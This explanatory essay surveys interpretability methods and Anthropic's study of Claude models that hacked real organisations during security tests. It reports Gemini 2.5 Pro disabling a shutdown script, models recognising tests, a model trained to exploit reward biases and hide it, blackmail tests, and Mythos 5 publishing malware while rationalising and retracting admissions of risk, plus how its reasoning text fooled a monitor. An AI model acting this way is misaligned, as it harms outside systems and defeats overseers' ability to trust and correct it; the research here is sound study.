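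How easily one answer can be explained depends as much on how many neurons are involved as on how readable they are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse as well as describable. They tested a Qwen model that uses only some of its parts for each token. In each layer, they switched off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

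inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The largest model has far more neurons, however, so it needs about twenty times as many for each token. Every one of them could have a clear label, and the explanation of a single word would still be far too long for anyone to follow. Ken Thompson's endgame table was no help to players for much the same reason.

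Other researchers are divided about the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that one called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot know whether the findings hold for commercial models whose designs are secret, though some probably do.

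However, the chess players who rated units in Leela's network found features much more consistent than neurons. They judged each neuron by what activated it, the approach Shone and Dunlap criticise, so neurons might do better on a different test. Nobody seems to have tried such a test on a chess network yet.

### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the field had made less progress than they had hoped and near-complete understanding still seemed far off. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that had come to matter most, which occurs in large models that act over many steps and write long chains of thought.

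The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a task where failure would be clear, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first. Its favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose failure rate in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference between the two while the model ran, the failure rate rose to about 8 per cent. The subtraction explained a good part of the perfect score without anyone having to know how the rest of the network worked.

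The team sometimes explains a model's behavior without examining its internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before the model could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. After reading the chain of thought, the researchers suspected that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and permit the shutdown. They changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence, for the reasons already given, but it suggested a test that could have counted against the researchers' explanation.

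Some researchers object that this approach gives up on fundamental discoveries, which people rarely make by aiming at a measurable task. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and think some researchers should continue the ambitious work. But they expect too many people to choose it, because it is more fun.

Anthropic's team, which developed the attribution graphs, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their components, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mentions the growing amount of reasoning that models leave unwritten, as well as incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate these incidents, the team has to find out what a model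 was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

These requests are for post-hoc explanations much narrower than a complete account of the network. An investigator who asks why a model broke into a company's server needs to know whether the model treated the server as real or as part of an exercise, and can ignore nearly everything else the network computed. The team also continues basic research, but some of it now describes a model's thinking at a higher level than single features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one of Anthropic's newer tools, which turns an activation directly into a written description.

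## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Reading an attribution graph takes hours, and every feature in it needs a label. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to translate activations directly into words. An investigator could then take the activation from the moment a model made a decision and read what information the model was using. Some researchers train a second model to answer questions about an activation or to describe it. Others calculate which words the activation makes the model more likely to say.

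### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they rescale the activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder and add it:

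new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes an answer as it would to any other prompt. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point the activation came from.

In one test, the researchers used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They recorded a version's activations while it gave a reply that didn't reveal the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. But for one of the three kinds of secret they tested, the oracle did worse than the best method that doesn't look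 inside the model, which was to have the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is".

The secret word was not in the prompt, so the oracle must have got it from somewhere else. But an oracle can answer most questions without learning anything about the model. Suppose an investigator asks an oracle whether a model regarded a loan applicant as unreliable. The oracle may work out from the activation that the applicant's letter mentions two missed payments, and answer yes for that reason, as any reader of the letter might. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this problem, called text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

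An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Sarkar's objection to self-explanations applies here too, since an oracle can produce text that fits the question without using the activation.

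### Descriptions tested by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions and no known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

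loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers train the reconstructor directly to reduce this error, and they reward the verbaliser for writing texts that lead to a small one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. This works like the r² of the chess probes, and the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

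This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. But the verbaliser therefore starts out imitating plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, so the plausibility of its descriptions is no evidence that they are faithful.

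The researchers also tested the descriptions for hidden codes. If the reconstructor relied on a code in the choice or order of words, it should fail when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

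### Editing a description

A description of an activation might still be accurate but irrelevant to what the model does next. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which an earlier Claude model had planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Their descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions. Then they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break.

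With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some other lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme.

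Perhaps the push made Claude more likely to write the word "mouse", whatever it was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions above the request contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers. Claude almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to the activation there. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or after a random push. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular number, so it probably changed something that Claude's choice depended on.

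The behaviour depends heavily on the details of the setup, though. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Claude chose an even number, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour with the public version of Opus 4.6.

These descriptions have also helped explain behaviour that nobody had set up. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian. They suspected that training had taught Claude to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. When they searched the training data, they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An investigator using an oracle would have had to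 think of asking whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that number, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that Claude registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph is much stronger evidence for where 491 came from than for this interpretation.

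### Details that were never there

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Anyone can easily catch such confabulations by checking them against the model's input.

To find out which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the checkable claims in each description and judge whether they were true. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens. An investigator who reads "Korean court history" at eight tokens in a row can therefore be fairly confident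 of that theme, but should doubt a king's name that appears once.

The method itself probably explains this pattern. The wrong king's name may still lead the reconstructor to almost the right activation, because texts about two kings of the same dynasty have much in common. Deleting a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstruction improved.

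These checks work only for claims about the text. In a staged test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, a description of Opus 4.6's activations included the thought "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude hadn't written anything like this, and nobody can check directly whether it suspected a test. The method has made up quotations, so it may also have made up this suspicion.

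The researchers therefore checked whether mentions of being tested rose and fell as expected. The mentions were more common in tests than in real use, and generally became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also rose or fell when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

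This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect Claude's suspicion to some degree but, as the researchers point out, it does not show that Claude was suspicious in exactly 26 per cent of cases. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude stated it outright. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not reflect the suspicion.

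### Searching for a planted cause

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help someone find out why a model misbehaves. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

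An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours, which was that the model knew about these supposed biases and exploited them. Noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that attributed this to known biases of reward models.

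The descriptions helped, but the agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. They mainly helped the agents connect the odd behaviours they had already seen to the cause, and did little to reveal new ones. When the agents could search the documents that contained the fake study, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had also learned about the fake study. It could have mentioned reward models because of what it already knew rather than because of the activation. This possibility matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what influenced one particular recipe, though it may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden cause. Verbalisers trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation had some influence on what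 they wrote.

Another limitation is the amount of computation required. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator with a longer text has to choose which tokens to describe.

### Which words does an activation make more likely?

The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It takes much less compute and doesn't use a second model, which could produce a false explanation.

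Suppose someone slightly increases one number in the activation at layer ℓ. Each number in the final layer will change a little, both at that token and at later ones. A table that lists how much every final number changes for every number at layer ℓ is called a Jacobian. The researchers calculate such tables for 1,000 sample texts and average them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all the texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then treat the result like the output of the last layer:

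lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U contains a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging across texts separates a concept from how the model uses it in a particular text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", an activation that represents a spider makes the answer "8" more likely. In a story, the same activation might make "web" or "bite" more likely. These effects vary from text to text and largely cancel out in the average, but the effect on the word "spider" remains if the model tends to mention spiders when it represents them.

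For the question about legs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps changed the answer to match 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

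Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that Claude identified the animal first. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the study, counts these swaps among the study's most convincing evidence. When his team repeated the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the difference was less clear, and for some questions swapping the hidden step and swapping the answer worked about equally well.

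### The part a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to ask how much of a model's processing is available for it to report. They tested whether the representations that the lens finds have five properties:

| Property | Example | Wider result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report them | Claude thinks of a sport; swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes the sport it names | 88% of swaps put the new item among the five likeliest answers |
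| The model can call them up on request | Told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude represents "nine" and then "seven" | Targets often appeared with an instruction to think of them, and almost never without any instruction |
| The model reasons with them | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 legs to 6 | 70% of swaps worked in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Many tasks can use them | Swapping "France" for "China" changes the capital, the language and the continent | 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 at double strength |
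| Routine processing does not need them | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the language Claude names, but it continues the passage in Spanish | Results were similar across eight passages |

The researchers built the lens to find things the model could say, so the first result is partly a consequence of the method. The other four results are not, and together they suggest that the information a model can put into words is also what it uses for unfamiliar problems with several steps.

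The directions found by the lens never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. When the researchers split the representation of a concept into a part made of these directions and a remainder, the first part contained 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping the first part for another concept's put the new concept among the five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

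Variance measures the size of a signal, not the amount of computation or its importance, so it doesn't show that a model can report at most a tenth of what it does. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express, and the researchers think it captures only part of what the model can report.

Their experiment on line lengths shows more directly that a report can leave out information the model uses. They gave Claude a passage with lines of similar length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have used the line length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. The same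 swap now changed its answer to 65.

Suppose a user later asks Claude why it ended a line where it did, and Claude replies that the lines were about 46 characters long. The reply would be true, and line length did influence the break. But Claude would have put the number into a form it could report only because the user asked, and the reply would not show how Claude had used the length when choosing the break.

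Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest of these directions at every token, across a range of layers. Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero when they removed the directions across the widest range of layers. Its performance on mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working. This supports the earlier evidence that a model can do in writing some of the work it would otherwise have to do internally.

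The study borrows its framework from a theory of the brain. In this theory, specialised circuits do most of the processing separately, and a small shared part makes selected information available to many of them, including those for speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the averaging as the method's central idea. They find many parallels with the brain but also clear differences. For example, signals circulating in the brain keep the shared information active, whereas a language model passes information through its layers only once for each token. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while the lens typically finds about 25 active words, though many of these describe the same idea.

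In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache write that people can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well but often invent explanations for the rest of what their minds do. They suspect the same is true of language models, though they say the evidence is still limited. Their example is Claude's claim to have carried the one when it added 36 and 59.

### Reading too much into a list of words

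The lens doesn't show how the model arrived at a word. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the lens in the first group. It can show that "spider" was active and, with a swap, that the answer depended on it, but not how Claude got from webs to spiders. A list of words also leaves out how they relate to each other. "Threat", "engineer" and "shutdown" could mean that the engineer is threatening a shutdown or that someone is threatening the engineer.

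Some lists make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise. The lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the results on a small model from 2019.

Swaps are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was still reading. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it stated that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent.

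This suggests that Claude behaved well partly because it suspected a test, although it still declined in most runs without those directions. Nanda's less interesting explanation is that removing the direction for "fake" makes Claude less likely to write the word, and a chain of thought that never mentions a test may lead to a different decision. In that case the change would have worked through Claude's written reasoning, not through an unspoken suspicion. Nanda considers the comparison with the brain useful because it led to successful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such results afterwards.

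One reader of Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect when a small Qwen model was following a hint without mentioning it, a behaviour Chen and colleagues found in reasoning models. The lens scored 0.746, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

### What may have no short description

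When a decision takes several steps, a description in words has a reasonable chance of naming something that influenced it, because the steps seem to pass through concepts the model can report. The chance is lower for routine processing. If a model rates a loan applicant as unreliable because of many slight cues in a letter, the lens might show "unreliable" but none of the cues. An oracle or a verbaliser might then give missed payments as the reason, which would be plausible whether or not they affected the rating.

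High reconstruction scores do not show that words capture most of an activation, even when a written description is enough to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, because the reconstructor is also a language model. When it processes a description of a text as a rhyming couplet about a carrot, some of what it computes will resemble what the original model computed. The description can therefore help recover information that no person could find in it.

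Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the information in activations cannot be put into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it misbehave. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

Information that a model can't report may still have a short description. For example, "Claude keeps track of how long the line is" describes part of its routine processing well enough, but researchers had to discover this by experiment. A judgement that combines thousands of weak cues may have no such simple description. The same difficulty arises in explaining why a Go program's value network rates one quiet position slightly above another.

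## What does the reconstruction of one real decision look like?

Earlier in 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic has explained their behaviour twice. Its July explanation relied mainly on what the models had written while they worked. In September, it applied several of the methods described so far to the same runs, then withdrew the July explanation.

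The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, one each involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. It later found a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it has studied less closely. In the incident that now worries the company most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

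*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the July account, attributes the incidents mostly to a false belief. The models had been told that everything was simulated, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

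This explanation gives a belief as the cause of the models' behavior. It also excuses them, since Anthropic had asked them to attack a simulated target. Having both a cause and an excuse makes the explanation tempting to accept, but the evidence for the belief was largely the models' own reasoning text.

By September, Anthropic had written in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now sees both biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means interpreting the evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

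### What Mythos 5 wrote, and what it had seen

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the run and wrote down its reasoning as it went. Once it was online, it generally called its surroundings a simulation. At one point it noted that a website's defences seemed like those of the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that publishing the software there would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, saying it was fairly confident of this. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as a sign of staging.

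Anyone reading this text alone might conclude that the model considered the question and got it wrong. To check whether the evidence was misleading, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools separately to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or 1 per cent. It described the results as simulated 72 per cent of the time and ignored the question in the other 27 per cent.

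So Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Bias explains only part of the gap, though. The fresh copies had not seen the instructions that ruled out internet access, and anyone who had seen them would reasonably discount some of the signs. The copies also had to answer the question, while the original model could skip it. But one sentence in the instructions is a weak reason to explain away hundreds of results, and Mythos 5 never tried to check systematically.

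The reasoning text also misled an automatic monitor that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour after the fact, and in this case a reader would have understood the model's actions better without it. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results.

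### Stopping the model to ask

Anthropic's researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question, and let Mythos 5 reply as if someone had interrupted the test. They asked, for example, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, although by then it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

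The answers also depended on things unrelated to the evidence. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different kind of answer from a direct question about the internet. When a transcript grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary, and after the second replacement the share of answers acknowledging real effects rose from almost nothing to about 40 per cent.

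Sometimes Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these cases it retracted the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

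Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. That assumes the model has a settled belief, but the model may instead produce whatever view best fits the question and the work it has already done. Either way, the answers are poor evidence that the model sincerely believed in the simulation.

A model's admission of bias needs the same caution. The researchers gave the three transcripts to newer models as if those models had produced them, then asked whether the reasoning was biased. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always answered yes. They had made none of the decisions, so they could only have been judging the text. Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript about 23 per cent of the time. Even if it had done so every time, that would have shown only that it could recognise bad reasoning in the text, not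 that it remembered what had driven its actions.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

All of this still relies on the model's statements. The researchers could test its behaviour more directly by returning Mythos 5 to a chosen point in the run, editing what it had just seen, and letting it continue. If it attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that weakened this belief should have made it attack less often.

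The researchers did this at two points: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the software. In some runs they added details that made the surroundings look real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and in others signs of a simulation. At action 67, the signs of reality raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But whatever the researchers had shown it, the model kept acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs. At action 58, that share varied between 74 and 89 per cent, and neither kind of evidence had a significant effect on it.

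This result damages the July explanation most, because the behaviour stayed the same when the stated belief changed. But the belief still had some effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

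One explanation that fits both results is that Mythos 5 continued as long as it could treat the targets as possibly fake, and gave up a route only when the text ruled this out. Anthropic later built simulated exercises of the same kind, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In every harmful run, it treated at least part of the situation as fake. We would expect this if Mythos 5 used the claim that the situation was fake to justify continuing, but also if it sincerely believed the claim, which was true in these exercises.

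The experiments also turned up a cause that the reasoning text gives little hint of. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was equally clear each time, but it had less effect once the model had acted for even a few turns. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. The other two models showed the same pattern.

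Re-running has its own weaknesses. In the longer continuations, a Claude model had to make up the replies from outside systems, and an edited transcript never quite matches the original situation. The researchers also restarted the runs partway through, with the model's earlier actions still in the transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may simply continue what the model had already been doing. Other language models classified the results. A grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other, so the company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

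Anthropic says it trusts the reasoning text and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems backwards for this case. Both methods work only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which is in doubt here. Reading the reasoning text also misled the company in July. An edited re-run may be clumsy, but it can prove the model's account wrong.

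### Looking for unspoken doubts

The researchers then compared Mythos 5's written output with its activations. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description, and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

The template lens showed signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of the tokens in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched sample. Mythos 5 had not written any such hedges in the sentences about simulation. The written descriptions gave similar results. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19 per cent) came with a description that called something real. For example, while Mythos 5 was writing about a simulated payment page, one description mentioned a real payment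 page.

The description is hard to interpret because the payment page was real. The verbaliser that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real, so the conclusion may come from the verbaliser itself. The 19 per cent figure also means little until we know how often the word "real" appears in such descriptions for no good reason.

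Some descriptions even portrayed the model as rationalising. They did this repeatedly for 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4 per cent) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. One phrase they used was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may just summarise the text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and says they only "weakly" suggest a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The results add some support to the other evidence, but the conclusion about the model would be much the same without them.

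### Three models, three explanations

The July account relied heavily on one belief that the models supposedly shared. The closer study found that they had gone wrong in different ways:

| Model | What it took its target for | Main fault | Activation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Ignored strong evidence and carried on regardless | Weak signs of unspoken doubt |
| Research model | Part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company | Tested whether the internet was real but misread the results | Weak signs of rationalising |
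| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Never checked whether it had permission | None reported |

After its assigned target shut down, the research model at least investigated whether the internet it could reach was real. It used roughly 50,000 tokens and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the same evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged 31 per cent real and 38 per cent simulated. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

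The good ending that Anthropic welcomed in July may have been due to chance. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped, letting it continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of these runs. It never stopped when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. So the July account was probably right that recognising a real company led the model to stop, but anyone who used it to predict what the model would do next time would usually have been wrong. A small chance of stopping at each step could add up over a long run, but Anthropic does not know whether it does.

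Another edit suggests that the model had kept going for so long because it had no way to end an impossible task without penalty. When the researchers gave it a command for doing so, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. Highlighting words in the original prompt could not have revealed this cause, because it was something missing from the prompt.

Part of the July account still holds for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had already noticed that this model recognised its target as real and carried on. When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to enter the system. The edited re-runs show that its view about permission was the one that mattered. A record proving that the business was years old made almost no difference. The model went on interacting with the company's systems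 in about 67 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent without the record. A banner forbidding access cut this to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was harmless to the data. An explicit prohibition from the user cut it to zero.

When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it lacked permission. That question was leading, so the re-runs are better evidence. They suggest the model would have respected a clear prohibition but rarely considered whether one applied. In replays of the key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

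### No single cause in training

Explaining why Mythos 5 carried on does not explain why it came to reason this way. Anthropic searched its training records and did not find a single root cause.

Anthropic's classifier did flag milder examples of biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Often the model had argued that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. If training had directly rewarded such arguments, we would expect them to have become more common as it went on, but they didn't. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by pointing out, correctly, that a website was simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it has not shown that this happened to Mythos 5.

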